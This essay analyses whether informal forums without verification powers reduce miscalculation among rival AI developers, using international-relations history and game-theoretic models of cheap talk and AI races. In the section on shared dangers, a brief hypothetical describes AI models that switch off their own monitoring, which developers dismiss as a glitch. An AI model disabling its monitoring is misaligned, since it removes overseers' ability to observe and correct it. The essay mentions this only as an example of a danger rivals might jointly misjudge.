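# Do informal forums without verification powers reduce miscalculation among rival AI developers?

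## What an informal forum is and what miscalculation means

An informal forum is a body in which rivals meet regularly under non-binding terms and which has no power to inspect or punish its members. Competing companies and states often sit on the same councils and attend the same summits, many of which are informal forums. Supporters expect such forums to reduce miscalculation, which means acting on a false belief about a rival or about a danger both sides face.

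Suppose Company A and Company B are both frontier developers, meaning that they build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A plans to release a new model in six months, after a full round of safety tests. It hears that B has leased a great deal of computing power and concludes that B will release a stronger model within weeks, so it cuts its tests short and brings its own release forward. B had leased the computing power to serve existing customers, but it now sees A hurrying, infers that A has made a breakthrough, and hurries too. If their heads of research had met every month, B's might have explained the lease to A's. A might still have doubted the explanation, or believed it and cut its tests short anyway.

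### Talking and checking

Scholars define informal bodies differently. In *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal (2013) call an organization of states informal if it rests on no formal treaty or lacks a permanent secretariat, and they treat formality as a spectrum. In *Promoting Peace with Information*, the political scientist Dan Lindley (2006) calls an exchange informal when nobody has specified in advance what the members will reveal. He classes the Concert of Europe (the great powers' meetings after 1814), contacts between militaries and G8 summits as informal, and on-site inspections and peacekeepers' border patrols as formal. For AI developers, the power to check matters most, so a body with permanent staff and a written charter is still an informal forum if it cannot verify what its members tell it.

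Verification means checking a party's statements or conduct by inspection, audit, sensors or other independent means. It comes in degrees. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument, and they expect absolute certainty only rarely. A promise to "take safety seriously" hardly meets that definition, but a statement that a training run used less than a given amount of computing power does if someone independent can measure it.

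Many institutions combine discussion with verification. Lindley lists conferences, summits, observation missions, inspections, incident reports and shared intelligence as tools that a security institution may use alone or in combination. Suppose ten AI developers meet every quarter to describe their accidents, and three of them also let an outside auditor read their logs. The meetings are an informal forum and the audits are verification, although one organization runs both. If the ten stop racing, the audits may be the reason, so a test of forums has to separate the effects of the two activities or look at institutions that only hold discussions.

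Both activities are supposed to produce transparency, the availability of accurate information about rivals' capabilities and intentions, but transparency also has other sources. Lindley distinguishes the "cooperative" transparency of meetings and inspections from the "ambient" kind that comes from the press, trade and travel, the "coerced" kind that outsiders imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War, and the "unilateral" kind that a state obtains by spying or offers by its own threats and disclosures. He finds that institutions inform adversaries most easily where the press and intelligence services provide little information. AI developers can freely study one another's released models, so a forum can add the most information about unreleased models and internal test results, which its members also have the most reason to guard.

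### Four kinds of miscalculation

The literature on war uses "misperception" and "miscalculation" loosely. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) applies "misperception" to wrong inferences, wrong forecasts of consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react. *Defense Transparency* (Lindsay, 2011) uses "misperception" only for errors about the present state of the world, and "miscalculation" for plans that end in an avoidable surprise. Miscalculation in the broad sense covers both. Sorting errors by what they are about is more useful for judging a forum, because a meeting may correct one kind and not another.

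Companies A and B misjudged capability, meaning what a rival is able to do. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gives such errors great weight, reporting at least some false optimism about relative military power before every major war since 1740. In peacetime, he says, the more common mistake is to overrate the opponent, as Americans did in the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of 1955 to 1961. He concedes that he has not measured peacetime beliefs systematically, so the contrast rests on a general reading of history. Van Evera also thinks that false pessimism does less harm than false optimism, because a state that expects to lose is cautious about fighting. That may not hold in an AI race, where a developer that wrongly thinks itself slightly behind has a reason to speed up.

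Rivals can also misread each other's intentions, even when they know each other's capabilities. A laboratory might stop publishing its research because it fears theft, and a foreign government might take the silence for the start of a secret military program. Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders who know their own motives are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because it understood that the United States was no threat, but China did intervene. Underestimating hostility is also dangerous. Those who wanted to appease Hitler made this mistake, and a forum that spread false reassurance about a rival determined to race would make matters worse.

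Resolve is how much loss a rival will accept before it gives way. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. An AI company might announce that it will match, within a month, any model that a competitor releases without outside testing. The competitor thinks this is a bluff and releases its model without that testing, hoping for a year's lead. The company was serious, so both now skip their tests.

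Lastly, both sides may misjudge the danger they face together. All the participants in the First World War expected it to be short. Jervis thinks that the kaiser, the emperor and the tsar would have made concessions to avoid a general war had they known what it would bring. He thinks their mistakes about one another in July 1914 mattered less, since Germany would probably have fought even if it had known that Britain, France and Russia would all oppose it. Similarly, two AI developers might each let new models work unsupervised on internal networks. Each might have seen a model switch off its own monitoring once and dismissed it as a glitch, without knowing that the other had seen the same thing.

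### What more information could correct

A forum has the best chance of correcting that last error. The two companies hold pieces of evidence that mean little until they are combined, so each would gain from learning what the other saw. But a company may withhold an embarrassing test result for commercial reasons, and a forum can't alert its members to a danger that none of them has evidence of.

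Capability is also a matter of fact, and a rival could often explain its own in a sentence, but it may have a motive to mislead. States hide or exaggerate their strength for advantage, and Lindley notes that weak states may depend more on bluffing than strong ones and so have more to fear from transparency. Similarly, a developer that is behind might let its rivals and investors think otherwise.

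Intentions are harder to judge, because they can change and even open archives may not reveal them. Jervis recalls a historian's remark that the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to the Russian ambassador in London. But if the British had been able to read them, the Russians could have used them to deceive, and they would no longer have been good evidence. Statements of resolve have the same weakness, since a bluffer and a determined rival will both claim to be determined. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked.

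Listeners also make mistakes. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes on national misperceptions, points out that states are slow to absorb facts that clash with their leaders' beliefs, and that they overrate how well they have communicated. A 1973 meeting illustrates both problems, because a relevant message failed to get through even though the leaders of two rival states were speaking face to face. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis suggests that the Soviets may have thought they were giving the warning they owed under an agreement to consult. The Americans took this as a threat, and when war broke out that autumn they complained that Moscow had not warned them.

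Some rivals understand each other well enough and clash anyway. The United States and Japan exchanged ever stronger threats before 1941, and both held false beliefs, but Jervis argues that the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance. Similarly, two AI developers could know each other's models and plans, agree on the risks, and each consider first place worth those risks, in which case neither would be miscalculating. If each prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival does not remove the incentive to race. In an assurance game, where each would hold back if it expected the other to do so, a false belief about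 the rival can be the only obstacle to restraint.

It can be hard to tell whether rivals are miscalculating or have a real conflict of interest. Historians still disagree about whether Britain and France stumbled into a Seven Years' War that nobody wanted or were fighting for control of North America from the start. Rising hostility is therefore poor evidence of miscalculation. Lindley cites the political scientist Kenneth Oye's argument that deadlock may come more often from a lack of shared interests than from unwarranted fear. Lindley replies that information can still be useful in a deadlock, because it may show both sides that escalation would be too damaging, or persuade one of them to yield.

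### The claim as a chain

Lindley tests a causal sequence in which security institutions increase transparency and transparency promotes peace. For AI developers it helps to split the middle of that sequence, which gives four steps:

1. The forum carries information from one rival to another.
2. The recipient believes the information.
3. The recipient's beliefs become more accurate.
4. The recipient changes its conduct.

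Each step can fail separately. Members who only read out their press releases tell the others nothing new. A truthful account of the leased computers has no effect if Company A dismisses it. A listener who believes a lie ends up worse informed than before, so Lindley looks for cases in which institutions spread misinformation. And a company may come to see its rival accurately but keep racing.

Lindley would show that a forum informed someone by identifying who told what to whom, then finding that information in the recipients' own statements and assessments. For an AI company, good evidence would be an internal memo, written after a meeting, with a revised estimate of a rival's release date, followed by a decision to restore the full round of tests. Such documents are rarely public, and they can mislead because people record the beliefs they want others to think they hold. Jervis adds that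 probability makes mistaken beliefs harder to identify. If a company saw a 70 percent chance of a rival release in the spring and none came, its estimate may still have been sound, so a single case can seldom settle whether a belief was mistaken.

Calm relations are weaker evidence of accurate perceptions than they seem. Jervis remarks that scholars study conflict more than peaceful dealings, and he suspects that harmony owes more to routine and constraint than to accurate perceptions. A forum might therefore steady relations among its members by giving them habits of contact, without making their beliefs about one another more accurate. Members would benefit from the steadier relations even though the forum had not reduced miscalculation.

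A test needs to compare what rivals in a forum know and do with what the same rivals would have known and done without it. Lindley uses European diplomacy before the Concert as his baseline. In the opening example, Company A might have read the truth about the lease in a newspaper a week later, in which case the monthly meeting would have saved a week. Comparing members of a forum with outsiders is less reliable, because developers already inclined to restraint may be more likely to join.

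### Two starting positions

The optimistic view comes from Van Evera, who writes that "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war". He reasons that states seldom fight when both know who would win and how much harm the war would do. Applied to AI, this suggests that any channel carrying accurate information is worth having, and a regular meeting is easy to set up. But Van Evera is endorsing openness itself, and in the same book he lists heavy reliance on international institutions to resolve conflict as one of the peace ideas that have failed.

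Lindsay qualifies the optimistic claim, arguing that more information does not build trust by itself and can undermine it. To help, information must be credible, which for him means that the sender would lose something by faking it. That loss may come from domestic political constraints, monitoring by a third party, or giving up a threatening capability. An informal forum supplies none of these on its own. He also describes a circular dispute in which Washington says it cannot trust Beijing without more transparency, and Beijing replies that it cannot be transparent without more trust.

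An early statement of the more demanding view is the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Many AI developers had by then published ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company lived up to them. Brundage and colleagues asked, among other questions, how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practice rather than cutting corners. They argued that checkable claims would ease the pressure on everyone to cut corners, and they compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on the laws, standards and institutions behind an aircraft rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. They did not think verification would be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives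 with the public interest. Their argument was also a forecast about incentives, and they were still recommending pilot schemes and a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits.

On both views, accurate information about rivals is valuable. The views differ on whether a competitor will believe a statement it cannot check, which depends on what the speaker would gain by lying.

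## Game theory of talk that cannot be checked

Game theorists approach the problem by asking what each kind of speaker would say if the listener believed it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of an employer who has a well-paid job for an experienced applicant and a badly paid one for a novice, and who cannot check what applicants tell him. Normally every applicant would claim experience, and the employer would learn nothing. If the well-paid job is flying a plane, lying still carries no penalty at the interview, but a novice who is believed may end up crashing, so the employer can learn something from an applicant's account of his flying hours.

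### How much a speaker can convey

The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, the sender reports only which part of a range the number lies in.

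Suppose Company A will release its next model within the next ten months, and Company B considers every date equally likely. B wants to prepare for the true date. A wants B to prepare for a date one month too late, which would give A a small head start. A therefore can't credibly tell B the exact date. If B took A's stated date at face value, A would add a month, B would learn to subtract it, and A would then add two.

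A can still say truthfully whether the release will come within three months or later. If A says "within three months", B prepares for month 1.5, the middle of that period, and if A says "later", B prepares for month 6.5. When the true date is exactly three months away, A would like B to prepare for month 4, which is equally far from months 1.5 and 6.5. For any earlier or later date, the truthful message brings B's preparation closer to what A wants, so A has no reason to lie. If A wanted to mislead B by two and a half months or more, B would learn nothing from any message.

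Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in their proof that such equilibria exist, but leaves the theorem unchanged. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*, every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to make them informative, and this is the only equilibrium when one side's gain is always the other's loss. AI developers compete for customers and staff, but they would all lose from a serious accident, so some information could pass between them.

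### Why rivals misrepresent themselves

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war is costly and there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. The stronger state can expect 70 from a war and the weaker state 10. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting.

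Fearon concluded that two things can keep rational leaders from such a settlement. The first is that each side has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If the stronger state's chance of winning were 95 percent, the weaker state would do better to hand over the whole territory than to fight. A state with an 80 percent chance therefore gains by claiming 95 percent, and its opponent has reason to doubt the claim even when it is true. The second is that a state may be unable to commit credibly to respecting a settlement once it has grown stronger.

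An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both mechanisms to states competing to build superintelligent AI and gives more weight to commitment problems. If that is right, a forum of governments has a limited role, because a state may fully understand its rival's present intentions and still fear what the rival will do with a decisive lead.

Many scholars went on to treat diplomatic statements between adversaries as worthless. According to Trager, Fearon was more careful and called the importance of cheap talk in international disputes unclear, although his work as a whole suggests that such talk has no effect.

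### A worked example

Whether talk can help depends on the payoffs, and a small change in them can reverse the answer. In the table below, Companies A and B each choose to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 for each | 0 for A, 3 for B |
| **A races** | 3 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

Both companies like mutual restraint best, so this is an assurance game. But a company that holds back alone gets nothing, while one that races gets at least 2. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better for A only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds.

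If A puts the probability that B will hold back at one half, holding back is worth 2 to A and racing is worth 2.5, so A races. Suppose B then says at a meeting that it will hold back, and A believes it enough to raise the probability to 80 percent. Holding back is now worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A holds back, even though B's statement changed none of the payoffs.

If the payoff for racing while the rival holds back rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible probability, so A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back, and no message can help. The usefulness of a forum can therefore depend on how much its members expect to gain from racing while their rivals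 hold back.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk may fail even with the first set of payoffs. If A plans to race, it gets 3 when B holds back and 2 when B races. If A plans to hold back, it gets 4 when B also holds back and 0 when B races. A wants B to hold back in both cases, so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do, and the promise is no evidence of its plans. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

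*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejected both the assumption that talk generally leads to efficient results and the assumption that it is never credible. According to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an earlier version of Charness's paper, Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would lead to the better outcome anyway.

The payoffs give some support to this suspicion. If A expects B to believe its promise and hold back, A does best by keeping it, since 4 is more than 3, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma A would do best by breaking it. Here A would break the promise only if it doubted that B believed it. But B cannot tell from the promise whether A has such doubts, so Aumann's point holds as a matter of logic. Whether it holds in practice depends partly on how people behave, and Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found experimental support for Aumann in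 *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*.

### How a few committed racers can frighten everyone

In the worked example, each company knows the other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied the case where neither side knows them. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets zero. A state that builds pays a cost *c*, but gains μ, the value of being ahead, if the other does not build. A state that does not build loses *d* if the other does.

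Subtracting 4 from every payoff puts the worked example in this form. Racing then lowers a player's payoff by 2, being ahead raises it by 1 and being left behind lowers it by 4. Changing the 3 to a 5 raises μ, the value of being ahead, from 1 to 3, which is more than the 2 lost by racing. Any player for whom this loss is smaller than μ will race whatever the other does, and can be called a committed racer.

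Each side knows its own cost but not its rival's. Baliga and Sjöström interpret the cost broadly, to include a leader's conscience, domestic politics and other uses for the money. They treat the two costs as independent, so a state learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own.

A numerical example shows the effect of this uncertainty. Suppose that for two AI developers, being left behind means a loss of 4, being ahead means a gain of 0.15, and each developer's cost of racing is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3. The 5 percent of developers with costs below 0.15 are committed racers. A developer with a cost of 0.3 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. But there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is a committed racer, and the loss from being left behind is so large that this developer races as well. So does every other developer with a cost of up to about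 0.34, which raises the share of developers that race to 11 percent.

Other developers can follow the same reasoning. They now face an 11 percent chance that their rival will race, so 20 percent of them race. That share rises with each further round of reasoning, to 30, 44, 61 and 84 percent, and then to everyone. All these rounds take place in the developers' heads before anyone acts. The two companies are then certain to race, even though both would very probably have preferred restraint.

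Jervis argued in 1978 that such spirals occur partly because leaders do not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders fully understand the spiral and race because of it, so a seminar on the dangers of racing would not help them.

Fear does not always spread this far. It reaches everyone if, for every cost *c*, *d* times the share of players with costs below *c* is at least *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds when costs are evenly spread, as in the example. If nearly all developers had costs close to 2, and everybody knew it, the same 5 percent of committed racers would frighten hardly anyone else. The spiral also cannot start if one side's preferences are common knowledge. A forum might therefore help by reducing its members' uncertainty about one another, even if some doubt remained, provided they had reason to believe what they heard.

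### How two words can stop the spread

Baliga and Sjöström then let each side make a non-binding announcement of "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides. They prove that players will not reliably announce the truth, with aggressive ones saying Hawk and peaceful ones saying Dove, and that a race is certain to follow. An aggressive player who says Hawk gives its rival a reason to arm, so it would rather say Dove.

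A less obvious arrangement works. The players with the lowest and the highest costs of racing both say Dove, and only those in between say Hawk. In the terms of the paper, the players are "very tough", "fairly tough" or "normal":

- Very tough players are the committed racers and others with costs almost as low. They say Dove because that is the best way to get a rival to hold back, and then they race.
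- Fairly tough players want above all to do the same as their rival. They say Hawk. If the rival also says Hawk, both hold back, because each now knows that it is not facing a committed racer. If the rival says Dove, both race.
- Normal players have high costs and also say Dove. They hold back if the rival says Dove too, and race if it says Hawk.

The resulting outcomes are as follows.

| | B is very tough, says Dove | B is fairly tough, says Hawk | B is normal, says Dove |
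|---|---|---|---|
| **A is very tough, says Dove** | Both race | Both race | A races alone |
| **A is fairly tough, says Hawk** | Both race | Both hold back | Both race |
| **A is normal, says Dove** | B races alone | Both race | Both hold back |

No player would gain by switching to the other word. A normal player who said Hawk would end up in more races. A very tough player who said Hawk would lose the chance to race alone against normal ones. A fairly tough player who said Dove would have to either race against everyone or trust a rival who might be very tough, and it likes neither option. Aumann's objection was that every speaker wants its rival to hold back, which is also true here. But the fairly tough players want even more to know what the rival will do, and they are willing to say Hawk to find out.

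A normal developer trusts a Dove message, even though committed racers send it too, because it rules out the fairly tough developers. With 5 percent of committed racers in the example above, about a sixth of developers are very tough, a fifth are fairly tough and the rest are normal. Hearing Dove raises the chance that the rival is a committed racer from 5 percent to about 6, since committed racers always say it. But fear spread from one level of cost to the next, and with the fairly tough developers' band of costs missing, it cannot reach the normal developers. A normal developer that hears Dove faces about a 20 percent chance that its rival will race, and it accepts that risk because its cost of racing is high.

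Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can bring the probability of a race as close to zero as one likes, provided that the value of being ahead is small enough, which also makes committed racers rare. The theorem does not specify how rare they must be. Solving the model's equations for the example gives these figures:

| Share of committed racers | Both hold back, without talk | Both hold back, with talk |
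|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Never | 45 percent of the time |
| 1 percent | Never | 66 percent of the time |
| 0.1 percent | Never | 87 percent of the time |

Talk helps a great deal in every row, but it makes restraint nearly certain only when committed racers are extremely rare. If they make up more than about 7 percent, this arrangement of messages cannot exist. The figures would change with a different spread of costs, but a forum of AI developers could expect the full benefit only if its members were almost sure that none of the others would race regardless.

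### What breaks the result

The most important condition is that being ahead is worth little. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) explain in *The Hobbesian Trap* that nothing can persuade a cautious player to trust a rival who is probably a committed racer. The 2004 paper mentions the outbreak of war in 1914 as a possible case, because Jervis thought that each continental power expected a major advantage from striking first. If the advantage looks large enough, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers who believe that the first to reach some capability level will dominate the field may be in that position, whatever they say about the value of caution. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might succeed in some cases where direct talk fails, but they leave this to future research.

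Even when talk sometimes prevents a race, it leaves honest, peaceful players open to exploitation. A committed racer has no reason to reveal itself, so in any such equilibrium committed racers must sometimes arm alone against peaceful rivals. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British. The British knew they could not easily assess Hitler's strength and thought trusting him was worth the risk, but he had no intention of respecting the treaties he signed.

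In an earlier British attempt, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" in 1912, a pause in building battleships, but Germany took a hawkish stance. In the model, one Dove and one Hawk lead to a race, and a naval race followed. The 1963 treaty banning some nuclear tests may have involved sincere Doves on both sides. These cases illustrate the categories but do not test the model, because Baliga and Sjöström assigned each government to a category after the event.

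The model also has several equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one people would reach. Members of a forum might all ignore one another and race as before. In another equilibrium, the messages are informative, but the two sides hold back only about half the time, even when committed racers are extremely rare. A forum might help its members reach a better equilibrium, though Baliga and Sjöström do not model how that would happen.

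Baliga and Sjöström's model has two further limits. First, it covers only uncertainty about what the rival wants. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier studied the danger that a faulty warning system raises a false alarm and each side fears that the other will attack by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström say that cheap talk cannot solve that problem if the warning system is at fault. Second, the model treats each state as a single actor with consistent preferences, but they note that extremists inside a country may want negotiations to fail. A company could be divided in a similar way if its safety staff attend the forum while its sales managers set the release date.

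### When a third party speaks

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström model two silent leaders and a third party, an extremist who wants leader A to act aggressively and knows how reluctant A is to do so. The extremist can only make a public statement, and everybody knows what he wants, so it seems that the leaders should ignore him.

The timing of the extremist's statement is informative. If A is going to be aggressive anyway, or is too peaceful to provoke, a provocation would only make B more hostile, so the extremist keeps quiet. He speaks when A is a moderate who would otherwise hold back but could become aggressive out of fear. On hearing him, B expects A to turn aggressive and acts aggressively in self-defense. A expects this response from B, so it acts aggressively too. Baliga and Sjöström cite Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which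 helped spark the Second Intifada, as an example of such a provocation.

Even the extremist's silence makes conflict more likely than it would be if he did not exist. When he says nothing, B can infer that A is not one of the moderates he would have provoked. A must then be either very peaceful or already aggressive, which makes B more wary. Both leaders are worse off whatever the extremist does. This includes an aggressive A who shares his aims, because such an A also wants B to hold back.

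For AI developers, the extremist might be an investor with friends on Company A's board who publicly declares that A must beat Company B no matter what. The companies could use a forum to agree to ignore him. But each would urge calm whether or not it meant to stay calm, which is Aumann's problem again. Leaders who let a provocation pass may also look weak to their own side, and Baliga and Sjöström think President Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he handled the Iran hostage crisis ineffectively. They say it is not known how far two sides can counter a provocation by exchanging messages of their own.

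A third party who wants peace has no comparable power when both sides are acting out of fear. He would call for restraint whatever he knew about A, so B learns nothing from his call. An AI forum chair who always appealed for calm would have the same problem. A chair who warned members only when there was cause could be more informative, but only if members believed that he was not always trying to soothe them.

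### When checking makes things worse

Despite these difficulties, verification may not always be a safe replacement for talk. Theorists treat the two separately. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in models of verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, so silence can be revealing. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a model of this kind in which inspections can lead to war.

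A large state is deciding whether to attack a small state that may have acquired powerful weapons. A fearful large state will attack an armed neighbor to remove the threat, while a greedy one will attack an unarmed neighbor to seize its resources. If the small state knows which type it faces, it has a reason to reveal the truth, by admitting inspectors to prove that it is unarmed or by displaying its weapons. If it doesn't know, it may do best to hide whether it is armed. In some conditions, the doubt is enough to deter a greedy neighbor without provoking a fearful one to attack. Compulsory inspections would then provoke a fearful neighbor if they found weapons and tempt a greedy one if they found none.

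Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes, so the harm comes entirely from accurate information. That harm depends on one side not knowing whether its rival responds to strength by attacking or backing off. An AI developer that is far behind could face a similar choice if it did not know whether a rival who learned this would relax or try to pull further ahead. The model shows that the benefit of verification depends on what rivals will do with the results, but it does not show that cheap talk is generally better than inspection.

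### How a private warning can be credible

The messages considered so far are mostly assurances of restraint. Trager's model deals with threats, and he argues that even a private threat can be informative. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was private, so no public could punish Germany for backing down, and Germany had moved no troops. Yet from then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

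Trager attributes this to the risk Germany was taking. Earlier models usually gave a threatened state only two choices, to give in or to stand firm. A real state can also build weapons, find new allies or strike first, which hurts the state that made the threat even if that state later backs down. Germany knew that its answer might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's enemy in the war of 1870. A government that cared little about Austria-Hungary would not have taken that risk, so Russia could infer that Germany did care.

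Company A might threaten, in private, to match any untested release by Company B. B may hold off, but it may also buy more computing power or release at once, before A is ready. If A is bluffing, either of the last two responses would leave it worse off than if it had said nothing. B therefore has some reason to take the threat seriously.

In Trager's numerical example, the threatened state initially sees a 14 percent chance that the other would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31 percent, and the absence of a threat lowers it to zero. The threatened state backs down 66 percent of the time after a threat and never without one. So a message that cannot be checked can more than double a rival's estimate and often change what it does, although the rival still thinks a fight is unlikely.

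Making a credible threat risks war, because in the other 34 percent of cases the threatened state arms itself and goes to war. The first state makes a threat 46 percent of the time, so about 16 percent of all encounters end in a war that follows a threat. Trager reports that this form of communication still made conflict less likely overall across his simulations. That result applies to simulated states, and he uses the history of 1876 mainly as a case that other theories of credible signals explain badly. Rivals who expect to meet again may also hesitate to bluff in order to protect their reputations, but Trager's mechanism works even in a single encounter.

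When talk cannot be checked, promises of restraint are less informative than warnings. A warning is informative because the rival may react in a way that hurts the speaker. If Company A says it will hold back and Company B believes it, B is likely to relax, which suits A whether or not the statement is true. On this account, a forum whose members exchange blunt warnings about how they would respond to one another could be more informative than one whose members exchange assurances.

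Warnings can also fail because of how much the threatened state's preparations would affect a war. If preparations would make no difference, every state has an incentive to threaten, so nobody learns anything from threats. If they would be very effective and the threatened state is unlikely to give way, a state that intends to fight will hide this to catch its opponent unprepared. Trager's example is Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, where an explicit threat would most likely have led Iraq to mobilize its air defenses. He calls some conflicts of this kind "diplomatically avoidable" because the other side would have backed down if warned. An AI developer that had decided to release its model early might likewise not mention this at a forum's meetings, because a rival that knew would bring its own release forward.

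## Models of races and long rivalries in which sharing information can help or harm

In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game, each side either races or holds back. AI developers also decide how carefully to race, such as whether to cut a few weeks from their safety tests. In several models of that choice, even accurate knowledge of its rivals can lead a developer to make a disaster more likely.

### Two teams and one prize

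*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.3, its AI has a 30 percent chance of working as intended and a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

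A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose Company A has a capability of 1.5, Company B has 1.2, their enmity is 1, and both know all this. B has nothing to lose by dropping its precautions, which would give it a score (capability minus safety level) of 1.2. To stay ahead, A must lower its safety level to 0.3, so it wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

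If the enmity is 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers its score to 0.9. B could win only with a safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.3 to B (half of 0.6), so B doesn't try to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

If enmity is again 1, but each company knows only its own capability and that the maximum is 2, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is 25 percent instead of 70 percent, because A doesn't know that B is so close behind. If neither company knew even its own capability, both would take full precautions.

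Knowing the rival's capability can also make A safer. If B's capability were 0.4 and A knew it, A could take full precautions and still win. Without that knowledge, A would stay at 0.75 and run a needless 25 percent risk. The overall effect of sharing information therefore depends on how often the rivals turn out to be close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

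| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to skimping on safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which quickly becomes rare as the maximum rises. When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close matches, which can also occur between two strong teams. In the last row, however, sharing information reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues say in their summary that danger increases as teams know more about one another, but their formulas support this only for some values.

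They also point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they expect that joint projects and shared discoveries would reduce enmity. A forum might both reveal capabilities and reduce enmity. With a maximum capability of 2, a forum that revealed capabilities and halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk from 33 to 23 percent. If it halved enmity without revealing capabilities, the risk would fall to 19 percent. In this example, all of the benefit comes from better relations, and revealing capabilities cancels part of it.

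The number of rivals also matters. With five teams, a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 60 percent if nobody knows anything and about 67 percent in both other conditions. Revealing rivals' capabilities makes almost no difference with this many teams, because one of them is usually close behind the leader.

### When luck affects the outcome

The team with the higher score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome depend partly on luck. A race in their model is "decisive" if a small lead in performance gives a large advantage. Under their formula, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

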